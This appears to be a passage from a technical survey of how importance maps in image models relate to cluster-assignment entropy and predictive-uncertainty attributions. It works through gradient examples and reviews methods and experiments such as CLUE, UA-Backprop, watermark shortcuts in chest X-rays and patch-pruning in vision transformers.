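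B also contributes four times as much to the variance of the output (4² · 0.25 compared with 1² · 1), because the head relies so much more on this cleaner region. The same pattern holds in head 1, where the clear bonnet contributes 0.64 and the ambiguous strip contributes nothing.

This prediction holds only if the noise occurs in training because, as Postels and colleagues note, a network learns to compensate only for noise on the data it was trained on. A region that is ambiguous for a reason absent from training, such as an unfamiliar coat, may keep its full weight. For classifiers, the penalty also depends on the predicted probabilities. With two classes, it is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when both classes are equally probable and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 0.99. The pressure to avoid noisy regions is therefore weak on images that the network already classifies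 with confidence.

The third condition is that the noise in different regions is independent. In Wilming and colleagues' example, the classifier gives weight to the noise-only input because the same noise also affects the informative input. If the glare on the wall makes the wall's feature vector ambiguous, the same training objective produces a positive correlation between entropy and importance.

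## Taking gradients of a cluster assignment or of an uncertainty score

The maps of importance and assignment entropy differ because of the head, so they might agree if we left it out and differentiated the cluster assignment itself. Whether they do depends on whether we differentiate the probability of a cluster, the logit of that probability, or the entropy. Researchers face a similar choice when they look for the regions responsible for a network's uncertainty about its final output.

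### Three gradients of one assignment

In the two-region example, region A lies halfway between the centroids **μ**₁ (car bodies) and **μ**₂ (people), which are 2 apart, region B lies on **μ**₁, and *β* = 1. With two clusters, the assignment logit is log(*p*₁/*p*₂) = *β*(*d*₂² − *d*₁²). The squared terms in the region's vector cancel, which leaves a linear function with the same gradient everywhere:

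∇ log(*p*₁/*p*₂) = 2*β*(**μ**₁ − **μ**₂).

The probability *p*₁ is an S-shaped function of this logit with slope *p*₁*p*₂, so

∇*p*₁ = 2*β* *p*₁ *p*₂ (**μ**₁ − **μ**₂).

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is largest at a tie. The gradient of *p*₁ therefore has length 1 at A and 0.07 at B, and its map ranks the regions in the same order as the entropy map. The gradient of the logit has length 4 at both A and B, so its map is uniform and doesn't show which regions are ambiguous.

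For the entropy itself, the chain rule gives

∇*H* = log₂(*p*₂/*p*₁) ∇*p*₁.

At A, the two probabilities are equal, so the logarithm and the gradient are both 0, even though A has the highest possible entropy. At B, the gradient's length is about 0.41 bits per unit of distance.

| Quantity | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 bit | 0.13 bits |
| Length of the gradient of *p*₁ | 1 | 0.07 |
| Length of the gradient of the logit | 4 | 4 |
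| Length of the gradient of the entropy | 0 | 0.41 bits per unit |

The entropy gradient peaks at about 1.29 bits per unit, where the probabilities are roughly 0.82 and 0.18, and falls towards zero as they become more equal or more lopsided. Its map is therefore not simply the entropy map in reverse. If the feature vectors change gradually from car to person across the person's outline, the entropy map shows one bright band there, while the gradient map shows two, with a dark line between them where the entropy is highest.

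The gradient is zero at A because the entropy is at a maximum there. Moving A's vector by 0.1 towards either centroid lowers the entropy by only 0.03 bits, but moving it all the way lowers the entropy by 0.87 bits. The entropy measures how uncertain the assignment is at a point, while its gradient measures how small changes from that point would affect the uncertainty.

Even the agreement between entropy and the gradient of *p*₁ has limits. The gradient also depends on the distance between the centroids. For a tie between the two "car door" clusters that are only 0.2 apart, its length is just 0.1 instead of 1. With more than two clusters, the formula becomes

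∇*p*ₖ = 2*β* *p*ₖ (**μ**ₖ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ **μ**ⱼ).

Suppose we add a third centroid at (1, 0), where A's vector is, and keep *β* = 1. A's entropy rises to 1.41 bits, and its nearest cluster has a probability of 0.58. The gradient of that probability is zero because no small move of A's vector would raise it.

These results hold for gradients with respect to the feature vector. Computing a pixel map multiplies these gradients by the encoder's derivatives, so the map also shows how strongly each pixel affects the vector. A pixel map of the logit can therefore vary across the image for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

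### Rewriting k-means as a network

Explaining why a vector belongs to its cluster usually requires a score for each pixel. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) explains the assignment logit rather than the probability, because the probability levels off at 1 while the evidence for a cluster can keep growing.

They first rewrite the finished clustering as a network with two layers, which requires no training. To explain membership in cluster *c*, the first layer computes one number for every competing cluster *k*:

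*h*ₖ = 2(**μ**_c − **μ**ₖ) · **z** + |**μ**ₖ|² − |**μ**_c|².

This is the squared distance to the competitor minus the squared distance to *c*. The second layer combines these numbers into the logit:

*f*_c = −log Σₖ exp(−*β* *h*ₖ), summed over the competitors.

The result behaves like a soft minimum, since a vector belongs to *c* only if *c* fits it better than every competitor does. With *β* = 1 and two competitors at *h* = 1 and *h* = 3, the logit is 0.87, so the closer competitor largely determines it.

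Kauffmann and colleagues then distribute the logit over the inputs by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output value back one layer at a time and gives each unit a share based on its contribution. In the example with two competitors, 88% of the logit goes through the closer one and 12% through the other. If the vectors come from an encoder, the propagation continues through the encoder to the pixels.

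The scores add up to approximately *f*_c, though constants in the network can absorb part of this total. For the "car bodies" cluster, *f*_c is 0 at A and 4 at B, so the total relevance is larger for the clear region, B, while the gradient of *p*₁ is larger for the ambiguous region, A. Kauffmann and colleagues saw a similar effect when they grouped the vectors of VGG16, an image classifier, into eight clusters per image. Some clusters in the deepest layer had faint heatmaps, which they attribute to low assignment probabilities.

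Their main test used handwritten digits. They fixed the clusters to match the ten digit classes and built three versions: ordinary k-means on pixels, one based on similarity to ten reference images per class, and k-means on the features of a small network. They set *β* so that the highest assignment probability averaged 0.9, or 0.8 for ordinary k-means. This is a practical rule for choosing *β*, although the researcher still has to choose the target value.

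For each digit, they found the nearest image with no net evidence for the digit's cluster. They then replaced the digit's pixels with that image's, starting with the most relevant, and tracked how fast the logit fell. Relevance propagation did better than both the squared gradient and gradient times input. Integrated gradients and a simple linear approximation did better still, but both used the same replacement image as their reference point, which gave them an advantage in this test. Both also need a compute-intensive search for that image, while relevance propagation needs only one backward pass.

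The test supports using the method to explain cluster evidence. It does not show how well the method works on clusters that k-means finds by itself, because the digit labels determined the clusters.

Separating the relevance by competitor can show the source of an ambiguity. In one image of a 3, the main competitor was 5, and the relevance for that comparison lay at the top of the digit. For region A, a researcher could look for the pixels that favour "people" over "car bodies". This would help distinguish a tie between two different objects from a tie between two versions of the same object.

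### When the answer and its uncertainty depend on different regions

The same calculus applies to predictive uncertainty. For a single network with two classes, the entropy of the prediction depends on the input only through the difference between the two logits, *D* = *z*₁ − *z*₂. Its gradient is therefore

∇*H* = *H*′(*D*) ∇*D*.

The factor *H*′(*D*) is the same for every pixel, so if we take absolute values and scale each map to its own maximum, the entropy map is identical to the saliency map for the difference between the logits. This fails only when the logits are exactly tied, because the entropy gradient is then zero everywhere. The two maps can also differ when the network has more than two classes, when several networks contribute to the prediction, or when the network has a separate output for its uncertainty.

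In *AutoSourceID-FeatureExtractor*, Stoppa, Ruiz de Austri and colleagues (2023) trained an astronomy network with such separate outputs. Its inputs are 32-by-32-pixel telescope images, each centred roughly on a source such as a star. It estimates each source's horizontal position, vertical position and flux (the amount of light received), with an error bar for each. The network first learns the three estimates. A second branch then learns the error bars while training continues to refine the estimates.

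Stoppa and colleagues computed saliency maps by averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image. The maps for position and flux were concentrated on the source. The maps for the two position error bars were also concentrated on the central pixels, but the map for the flux error bar spread over a wide area around the source.

This pattern makes physical sense because the background can greatly affect the error bar while barely changing the estimate. Suppose a detector counts 1,000 photons from a star and 3,000 from the background sky. The random error in a photon count is about the square root of the total, here 63. If the background doubles to 6,000, the error rises to 84, but subtracting the background still gives an estimate of about 1,000 for the star. Stoppa and colleagues show maps for only one source, so their example illustrates the difference but doesn't establish how often it occurs.

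### Changing an input until the network is certain

Depeweg and others (2017) proposed an early way to explain predictive uncertainty, which takes the gradient of the uncertainty with respect to each input and averages its size over many test cases. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) criticises this approach because the gradient may point towards inputs that do not resemble real data. In its example, a step along the gradient turned an unclear handwritten digit into a noisy image that the network classified with low uncertainty, even though the digit was no clearer.

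Their alternative, CLUE, searches for a similar but realistic input about which the network is certain. It uses a generative model that turns a short list of numbers **u** into an image *G*(**u**), and minimises

*H*(*G*(**u**)) + distance between *G*(**u**) and the original image.

Comparing CLUE's result with the original input shows what had to change to reduce the uncertainty. For an unclear digit, CLUE might redraw the lower part. Unlike the gradient at a tie, this comparison can reveal a large reduction in uncertainty even if small changes would have almost no effect.

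Antorán and colleagues tested whether such examples helped people predict when a network would be uncertain. Participants saw one uncertain case and one certain case, then judged whether the network would be certain about a third. The cases came from datasets on law students and on criminal reoffending. Ten machine-learning graduate students completed each version of the 18-question survey.

Participants answered 82.2% of the questions correctly when CLUE supplied the certain case, 62.2% when other people had chosen it, 61.7% when it was random, and 52.8% when it came from a step along the uncertainty gradient. Each question had two possible answers, so 52.8% is close to what guessing would score. This is good evidence against using a single gradient step to produce an example, but the study did not test gradient heatmaps or images.

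CLUE also depends on its generative model. When Antorán and colleagues used a model with too little capacity, the differences included details that the model could not reproduce, whether or not those details had made the classifier uncertain.

*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) combines this idea with integrated gradients. The method replaces the class score with the entropy, so the pixels' scores sum to the difference in entropy between the two ends of the path. In a photograph from a dog-versus-cat classification task, plain integrated gradients marked a leash and a human hand as sources of uncertainty.

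The starting point determines what the scores explain. Suppose a ten-class network gives every class equal probability for a black image, which is an entropy of 3.32 bits, and its prediction for a photograph has an entropy of 1 bit. If the black image is the starting point, the scores sum to −2.32 bits, so they explain why the network is less uncertain about the photograph than about the black image. Perez and colleagues instead start from an image that is similar to the photograph and that the network assigns to the same class with almost no uncertainty, so the scores account for nearly all of the photograph's entropy.

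In the cluster example, a straight path from the "car bodies" centroid to A would also give a total of 0.87 bits, although the gradient at A is zero. For images, Perez and colleagues take a path through a generative model to avoid unrealistic intermediate pictures. A straight path worked fairly well for simple greyscale images but less well for colour faces.

### Dividing an uncertainty score among pixels

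Searching for a new image takes time, and training a good generative model can be difficult. In *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) therefore use a single backward pass. They also want to avoid plain uncertainty gradients, which can become very small and produce scattered maps.

The UA-Backprop method has three steps. It first divides the uncertainty among the classes. For total uncertainty, class *i* receives −*pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the class's average probability over several networks. The method then splits each class's amount among the logits, in fractions that add up to 1. Finally, it computes a saliency map for each logit, scales each map so that its scores add up to 1, and adds the maps together, weighted by the amounts the logits received.

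The pixel scores are all positive and add up to the uncertainty, so they cannot show that a region reduces the uncertainty, as negative scores in integrated gradients can. The first step can also give most of the weight to an unlikely class. If two classes have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the unlikely one receives about 82% of the entropy. This may help find what suggests an alternative answer, but the map may then give little information about the network's main prediction.

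Wang and colleagues tested the maps by blurring the pixels with the highest scores and measuring how far the epistemic uncertainty fell. They used four image datasets and blurred up to 2% or 5% of the pixels. The largest reduction in uncertainty averaged 61% for UA-Backprop, compared with 54% for plain gradients, 56% for integrated gradients and 39% for CLUE.

The ranking varied between datasets. On photographs of house numbers, a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image reduced the uncertainty by 76% by blurring 2% of the pixels, against 63% for UA-Backprop. The test blurs pixels instead of making the changes CLUE recommends, so it favours methods that find pixels whose removal lowers uncertainty. The measure also uses the lowest uncertainty reached at any point during the blurring, so it misses any later increase.

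### Concepts that make a prediction uncertain

A pixel map can mark an animal's head without showing what about the head makes the network uncertain. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) address this by using concepts, which are recurring patterns that an algorithm finds in the feature vectors of image patches. They sort images into groups with low and high uncertainty, extract concepts from each group, and estimate how much the uncertainty varies with each concept's strength.

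For example, a classifier labelled a white wolf as a Samoyed, a white dog breed. The explanation of the prediction pointed to concepts for a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while the explanation of the uncertainty pointed to a wolf's head, fur and legs. The two explanations partly cover the same areas of the animal, so they differ in the patterns they identify as well as in location.

Roberts and colleagues also tested whether concepts help separate two causes of uncertainty. They mixed photographs of ten dog breeds with images of unfamiliar classes and distorted some of the dog photographs with blur or noise. They wanted to discard the distorted images but keep those of new classes, which could be useful for further training. Ranking images by the strength of noise-related concepts scored 88.4 on average, where 100 is perfect, while ranking them by total uncertainty scored 79.9.

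That comparison gave the concept method information that the uncertainty scores lacked. Roberts and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise noise, imitating a person who inspects the concepts and picks out the ones related to noise. The result shows that concepts can separate the causes once someone has identified them, which a single uncertainty score cannot do.

Ranking concepts by their estimated importance to the uncertainty scored slightly lower, at 86.1. Roberts and colleagues suspect that changing a concept in an already very uncertain image may barely change the uncertainty. This resembles the zero entropy gradient at A, although their method makes larger changes than the infinitesimal ones a gradient measures.

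### Using uncertainty to decide where to look

Some tasks depend on knowing what would change a model's uncertainty. For example, a vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images, may overlook a number in small type in a scanned table. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (Gröpl, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of the model's uncertainty to find parts of the image worth enlarging.

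Gröpl and colleagues take the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer and differentiate it with respect to the vector of each image patch. The length of the gradient is the patch's score. They smooth the resulting map, crop the highest-scoring regions, usually two, and give these to the model together with the original image. They then repeat the process on the enlarged regions until the map no longer becomes more concentrated.

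They tested four models on seven benchmarks. The largest gains were on V*, which asks about small details in crowded, high-resolution images. Accuracy there rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, for example from 57.6% to 73.3% for LLaVA-1.6. On GQA, which tests more general visual reasoning, accuracy fell by 0.8 points for one model and 1.5 for another.

The maps also matched the relevant text better than those of ViCrop, an earlier method based on attention (the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens). Their overlap with regions marked by people was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still modest but clearly better than ViCrop's 0.14.

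Another test suggests that using entropy specifically matters little. When Gröpl and colleagues instead differentiated the logarithm of the highest token probability, accuracy on V* was 73.29% rather than 73.30%. On DocVQA, a benchmark of scanned documents, it was 64.5 rather than 65.1. We would expect this from the two-class formula. If one token is clearly the most probable and the others keep roughly the same proportions among themselves, the entropy depends almost entirely on that token's probability, so both gradients rank the patches nearly the same.

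The method's success therefore shows that gradients can locate useful evidence, but not that uncertainty gradients do so better than ordinary importance scores. The choice of vectors probably matters more. An earlier method differentiated the highest probability with respect to the pixels, and its maps were diffuse in the examples Gröpl and colleagues show. They note that their method can miss a relevant region if the model gives it little importance, and that a model may misread the right region even after enlarging it.

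### Maps of missing and conflicting evidence

Entropy does not distinguish a lack of evidence from a conflict between strong pieces of evidence. Jeong and colleagues map the two separately. Their classifier outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ ≥ 0 for each of *K* classes. With *S* = Σₖ(*e*ₖ + 1), it assigns

belief in class *k*: *b*ₖ = *e*ₖ/*S*,  vacuity: *u* = *K*/*S*.

The beliefs and the vacuity, which measures missing evidence, add up to 1. With two classes and no evidence, the vacuity is 1. If each class has 4 units of evidence, each belief is 0.4 and the vacuity is 0.2. The predicted probabilities are 50% each in both cases, so the entropy is the same. A second score, dissonance, is high when beliefs in different classes conflict, as in the second case.

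To turn vacuity into a heatmap, Jeong and colleagues compute a saliency map *G*ₖ for each class and scale it to lie between 0 and 1. The vacuity at position *i* is

*u*(*i*) = 1 − Σₖ *b*ₖ *G*ₖ(*i*).

This is an inverted saliency map, weighted by belief. In one photograph of a cat, the beliefs were 0.35 for "cat" and 0.37 for "dog", and the vacuity was 0.28. The formula therefore gives every position a score of at least 0.28, and background that affects neither class gets a score of 1. But the encoder may represent that background clearly, in which case the background's assignment entropy would be close to 0.

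The dissonance map combines, in pairs, the saliency maps of classes whose belief exceeds 0.1. A position scores highly if both maps in a pair are strong and similar there. For the cat, the high-scoring positions were on the face and upper body. The formula is less suited to conflicts between separate objects, because it gives a high score only where the two class maps overlap. In a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist, the network assigned most of its belief to "parachute" and "church", because there was no class for statues, and the evidence for each came from a different part of the picture.

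The published values for another example, a brain scan from an Alzheimer's disease dataset, are inconsistent. The beliefs are 0.49 for very mild dementia and 0.36 for mild dementia, and the vacuity is 0.37. These add up to 1.22 instead of 1, so at least one of them must be wrong or refer to something else.

Jeong and colleagues tested the maps on five datasets by removing pixels in descending and in ascending order of score. An effective map should produce a clear difference between the two orders. The average differences were 0.44 for belief, −0.17 for vacuity and 0.14 for dissonance, all in the expected direction.

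The vacuity result adds little independent support. Positions with low vacuity have, by definition, high saliency for the believed classes, so removing them first is nearly the same as removing the most important pixels first. The evidence for the dissonance maps is limited on two of the datasets, where only five handwritten digits and 33 brain scans had any dissonance to explain.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the beliefs come from the whole image and the saliency maps only spread them over its regions. Suppose a picture shows a dog's face and its partly hidden body. The face alone might give a belief of 0.9 in "dog" and a vacuity of 0.1, while the body alone might give a belief of 0.3 and a vacuity of 0.7. A saliency map cannot recover these values from a single result for the whole picture.

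Jeong and colleagues suggest estimating them by dividing the image into segments and running the network on each one separately. An image with 50 segments would need 50 runs instead of one. The results would still depend on how the researcher draws the segments, and hiding one part of an image can change how the network processes another.

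## What experiments on images show

Only a few experiments compare feature clusters or uncertainty maps with importance maps quantitatively. One is in the paper that introduced NAS, the clustering method that preceded NAVE. Boubekki and colleagues tested whether five importance methods identify the same group of features as important in pictures of birds. They used a ResNet18 that classifies STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

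### One set of clusters and five importance methods

The researchers sorted the features of all the bird training images into ten clusters. Clusters 1 and 2 were mostly background, and cluster 3 seemed to follow vertical edges. Cluster 8 covered heads, tails, eyes, long feathers and a watermark on one photograph. They then computed importance maps for the test images and averaged the scores within each cluster.

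Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM++ pass a signal back from the output. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. XRAI averages pixel scores over segments that follow the edges in the image.

| Method | Top cluster | Cluster 8 | Other clusters | Top cluster (errors) | Cluster 8 (errors) | Other clusters (errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
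| Integrated gradients | 4 | 0.446 | 0.441 | 1 | 0.418 | 0.413 |
| LRP | 8 | 0.328 | 0.182 | 8 | 0.312 | 0.195 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 10 | 0.367 | 0.428 | 10 | 0.375 | 0.436 |
| RISE | 8 | 0.535 | 0.458 | 4 | 0.494 | 0.468 |
| XRAI | 8 | 0.544 | 0.358 | 8 | 0.533 | 0.377 |

The first three result columns cover correctly classified images, and the last three cover misclassified ones. For the correctly classified images, the top-ranked cluster is 4 with integrated gradients, 8 with LRP and 10 with Grad-CAM++, although the network, images and clusters are the same. Reports that call a cluster "important" therefore need to name the method used.

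The methods also differ in how strongly they distinguish cluster 8 from the rest. LRP gives it 1.8 times the average score of the other clusters. Integrated gradients gives it almost the same score as the others, and Grad-CAM++ gives it a lower one. Only such ratios can be compared between methods, because each method has its own scale.

When the network is wrong, LRP, XRAI and RISE all give the bird features in cluster 8 less importance relative to the average of the other clusters. The ratio falls from 1.80 to 1.60 for LRP, from 1.52 to 1.41 for XRAI and from 1.17 to 1.06 for RISE. Boubekki and colleagues conclude that only RISE links these features to correct predictions, because its top cluster changes from 8 to 4. Cluster 8 stays first for LRP and XRAI, but its ratio was also higher for those methods to begin with.

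These are hard clusters, so the experiment compares importance between groups of features. It does not test whether regions that fall between groups are more or less important than regions that clearly belong to one.

In a second experiment, Boubekki and colleagues tested whether the encoder's clusters help to find regions that matter. They removed parts of 1,000 test images, starting with the least important, and tracked the class score. The score stays high for longer with a better map, and the best possible result is 100. LRP maps scored 25.1 without averaging and 61.3 after averaging over NAS segments. They scored 69.3 after averaging over segments from SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position and uses no neural network. Averaging over larger areas evidently helped, but this test provides no evidence that the areas have to match the encoder's clusters.

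Another experiment searched for the order of removing image regions that keeps the network's score highest. In one photograph of a bird, every importance method had rated part of the bird most important, but the search removed the bird first. The network still recognised the bird from the bird-shaped hole that was left. Removing a region can create new evidence, so even removal experiments do not give a single, final measure of importance.

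NAS segments were more useful for finding the outlines of objects. On another set of bird photographs, Boubekki and colleagues drew a box around the area that each map highlighted and compared it with the bird's true box. With Grad-CAM++, the two overlapped by at least 70% in 9.9% of cases. Averaging over NAS segments raised this to 31.0%, and averaging over SLIC segments to 11.0%. They describe the improvement at this threshold as consistent across methods and networks, but for LRP on VGG16 the figure fell from 44.9% to 36.7%. These results show that cluster borders often follow object borders, but not whether the network relies on the object.

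### Twenty clusterings of a person in front of a car

The test with the person and the car, mentioned at the start, concerns only separation. In *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) clustered the features of a single STL-10 photograph twenty times for each of three ResNet18 networks, one with random weights, one trained on STL-10 and one trained on ImageNet. After each clustering, they painted every segment in its average colour, then averaged each network's twenty painted images. A pink silhouette remains in the average if most clusterings separate the person, but fades if they merge the person with different surroundings.

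No person appeared when the network had random weights. After training on ImageNet, the person's silhouette was visible with both 5 and 10 clusters. After training on STL-10, it was visible only with 10 and blended into the objects behind it with 5. A later sentence in the paper describes the silhouette as absent with 5 clusters without distinguishing the two trained networks, so this difference between them is somewhat uncertain.

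Boubekki and colleagues attribute the difference to the classes, since STL-10 has no class for people while ImageNet, by their account, does. The amount of data could also explain it. STL-10 has 5,000 training images, while ImageNet has about 1.2 million in a thousand classes, so a network trained on ImageNet learns to separate many more kinds of things. A fair test would be to train two networks on the same number of images, one with people among the labels and one without.

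Their test shows that how often a segment matches a labelled object can depend heavily on the training data. For a small vision transformer, the rate on one collection of photographs was 68.7% after training on ImageNet, 44.2% after STL-10 and 42.8% after chest X-rays. The same network with random weights reached 45.2%, and SLIC reached 43.1%. Training on the small STL-10 dataset or the unrelated X-rays therefore gave no better match than random weights.

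A larger vision transformer, also trained on ImageNet, reached only 44.1%. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that it may have learned spurious or overly complex features, but their test does not examine this. The network may still classify well despite the low rate, because a head can use features that k-means fails to sort into recognisable objects.

The claims about relevance go beyond these measurements. In the NAS paper, Boubekki and colleagues note that the segments do not isolate the person. They call this comforting because it would mean that the network does not treat the person as relevant to the label. They also conclude that the person ranks below the wheels in what the network has learned. Neither paper tests these claims by erasing the person and measuring the "car" score, as Shetty and colleagues did with other objects.

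The clusters are also consistent with the opposite conclusion. In one segmentation, the person shares a segment with both wheels, which Boubekki and colleagues consider more relevant to the prediction. If the person's feature vectors resemble those of the wheels, and the head treats similar vectors similarly, the person could raise the "car" score along with the wheels.

### Watermarks in chest X-rays

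A watermark gives a stronger reason to expect that a network relies on a particular region. Boubekki and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a single hospital. For some versions, they watermarked every training image without pneumonia with a small black box at a random position, so a network could separate the two classes by the box alone. They trained versions with and without augmentation (random changes to the training images that discourage such shortcuts).

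They clustered the features of 200 images from the last two blocks of layers into ten groups, and illustrated the result with two images of patients without pneumonia, each with and without a box. In the networks trained without boxes, adding a box changed the clusters in only one of the two images. In both networks trained with boxes, the clusters changed strongly. The area around the box had its own cluster in one of these networks and two in the other.

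In the network trained with boxes but without augmentation, the lungs no longer had clusters of their own. Apart from the box, only the part of the abdomen below the lungs stood out. Boubekki and colleagues conclude that this network strongly overfits the watermark.

The conclusion is plausible because the box was a perfect clue during training, but the evidence is indirect: the features grouped differently when the box was present. A direct test would add the box to an X-ray that shows pneumonia and check whether the network changes its answer to "no pneumonia". A saliency map for the same image could then show whether the gradients also mark the box as important.

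The clustering may also partly explain why the lungs are missing. K-means was limited to ten clusters. If the box produces feature vectors far from all others, using one or two clusters for the box can reduce the total squared distance most, which leaves fewer for the rest of the image. The network may still represent the lungs as distinct, but at distances too small for them to get a separate cluster. Running k-means again without the vectors near the box would show whether the lungs reappear.

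### A coloured patch that every method finds

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) changed a visual clue and measured the effect on a network's answers. They trained a small network to tell cats from dogs and, in 90% of cases, added a red patch to the cats and a blue patch to the dogs. The network classified 96.5% of test images correctly when the patches followed this rule. When the patch colours were random, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing, because it had learned to rely on the patch.

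Their clustering method assigns whole images, rather than regions, to clusters. At each of four layers it finds the nearest centroid, and the sequence of four cluster numbers is the image's path. Among about 10,000 images, three paths covered nearly everything:

| Path | Images | Patch colours | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4,578 | 4,576 blue | 52 | 4,526 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4,572 | 4,567 red | 4,531 | 41 |
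| 1, 0, 0, 2 | 847 | mixed | 416 | 431 |

The nearest neighbours of each image were consistent with this. For a test image with a red patch, more than 90% of the 75 most similar training images also had a red patch, even when the colours in the test set were random. Saliency maps for a cat with a red patch and a dog with a blue patch were also consistent with it, with nearly all the importance inside the patch. For two images with green and cyan patches, the importance was scattered.

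Kroeger and Bindschaedler take the agreement to confirm that the network relies heavily on the patch. The drop to 54% is the strongest evidence for this, because it comes from changing the patch itself. The saliency evidence consists of four images, and the paper is inconsistent about which four gradient methods it used. The text lists feature ablation where the figure shows gradient times input.

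Clusters and gradients were expected to agree here because the patch colour was both the main difference between the two groups of images and the clue the head depended on. The direction that separated the clusters was therefore also the one that affected the output. The same was true of head 2 in the earlier example, and it happens by design when a researcher plants a single dominant clue.

In the table, images with unusual patch colours share their first three clusters with the red-patched cats and separate only at the last layer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler allowed just two clusters at each of the first three layers, so an image with a green patch had to join either the red or the blue group. Hard clusters don't show whether these images clearly belonged with the red group or fit both groups almost equally well, but assignment entropy could.

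A second experiment measured how often clusters changed when the answer stayed the same. A network classified hair colour in portraits that were shifted by up to 5% and rescaled by up to 10%. On average, 78% of the cluster assignments stayed the same, while the reported accuracy was 92%. This accuracy is probably the share of predictions that did not change, because it is 100% for undisturbed pictures even though the network gets only about 87% of ordinary test images right.

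Kroeger and Bindschaedler recommend using cluster changes as an early warning that a network is becoming unreliable. But the comparison depends on the number of clusters. More clusters create more borders, and a vector near a border can change cluster after a tiny shift that doesn't change the head's prediction. The result still confirms, on a trained network, that hard cluster assignments can change while the predicted label stays the same.

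### Liver scans in which importance avoids uncertain areas

Huang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Self-supervised Neural Network for Liver T1ρ Mapping with Relaxation Constraint*, trained a network on MRI scans of 52 patients with fatty liver disease. The network uses two scans of the same slice to estimate T1ρ, a relaxation time that reflects the tissue's biochemistry, at every pixel, along with the data uncertainty of each estimate.

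Before scanning, the operators adjusted the magnetic field to be as even as possible over the liver, which lies on the left side of the image. This made the signal less reliable on the right side, around the stomach. The network's uncertainty was also higher on the right, averaging 3.74 in that half and 3.25 in the left.

Huang and colleagues then computed plain gradient saliency maps. High values also appeared in the unreliable right half for a network trained without the data uncertainty. The network trained with the uncertainty had far fewer high values there, and most were on the left or in other areas of low uncertainty. This fits the earlier prediction that a network can learn to avoid noisy regions, which would produce a negative correlation between uncertainty and importance.

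They judged the match by eye on example images and give no correlation. The way they computed the saliency also builds in part of the result, because they differentiated the training loss instead of the estimated T1ρ. For a pixel with error *r* and estimated uncertainty *σ*, the loss is essentially

*r*/*σ* + log *σ*.

For a fixed error, the loss is lowest when *σ* = *r*. Suppose two pixels have errors of 1 and 4, and the network has learned matching uncertainties. The derivative of the loss with respect to the error is 1/*σ*, so it is 1 for the first pixel and 0.25 for the second. If a feature affects both errors equally, the more uncertain pixel therefore contributes a weaker gradient. The comparison network's loss contains no *σ*, so its maps don't have this reduction.

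Differentiating the estimated T1ρ in the liver would avoid the problem and show whether the network uses the right half less. Even then, the uncertainty would be about the output at each pixel. A network could represent the stomach clearly as a distinct organ and still be unable to estimate its T1ρ.

### Similar heatmaps from good and bad networks

In brain scans, importance maps did not show a difference that was visible in the feature vectors. Schmid, Ospel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Performance Metrics*, used scans of 424 people to compare four objectives for training networks to predict the Fazekas score, which rates the severity of certain bright lesions in the brain's white matter from 0 to 3. They measured performance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the reference scores.

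On one split of the data, performance ranged from 0.19 for one objective to 0.70 for another. Yet the LRP maps of the four networks looked alike, with most of the relevance around the lesions. The networks apparently relied on the same regions but produced different predictions. These maps show where relevance falls, but they cannot show whether a network rates a lesion as mild or severe.

Schmid and colleagues plotted each scan's feature vector from the second-to-last layer on a plane, placing similar vectors close together. They coloured each point by epistemic uncertainty, which they estimated from 100 predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. In the best network, the scans formed clear groups by predicted score, and uncertainty was highest at the borders between neighbouring scores.

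Four scans lay well inside one group and had low uncertainty, but the network's predictions differed from the reference scores. Schmid and colleagues asked a radiologist who had not made the original ratings to rescore these scans. For comparison, the radiologist also scored four uncertain scans near the group borders and four that the network had classified confidently and correctly.

| Group | Changed scores | Average change |
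|---|---|---|
| Confident but misclassified | 4 of 4 | 1.75 points |
| Uncertain, near a border | 2 of 4 | 0.75 points |
| Confident and correct | 1 of 4 | 0.25 points |

The labels for three of the four confident errors changed by two points on a four-point scale, for example from 0 to 2. This suggests that some of the network's apparent errors came from doubtful reference labels, but four cases per group are too few to establish how often this happens. A changed label shows only that the original was disputable, since a third expert might disagree with both.

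The study shows that networks with similar importance maps can organise their features quite differently. It has no region-by-region uncertainty map to compare with the importance maps, because each scan has only one feature vector and one uncertainty value. The two-dimensional plot also distorts large distances, so only the neighbourhoods of points are informative.

### Attention entropy as a measure of importance

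Aizawa and Igaue (2026), in *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning*, use the entropy of each patch directly as an importance score. They wanted to make vision transformers faster by discarding patches that contribute little. For each patch, they compute the entropy of its attention weights over all the other patches, which is low if the weights are concentrated on a few patches and high if they are spread over many. In example images, objects tended to have low entropy and backgrounds high entropy, so the method keeps the patches with the lowest entropy.

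The experiment used photographs from 100 classes, which the full network classified with 86.74% accuracy. Keeping 70% of the remaining patches at each of three layers left about a third of the patches at the end. Accuracy was then 86.14% with ordinary entropy and 86.46% with EViT, an earlier method that ranks patches by the size of their attention weights. With Rényi entropy, a variant that gives more influence to the largest weights, accuracy was 86.72%.

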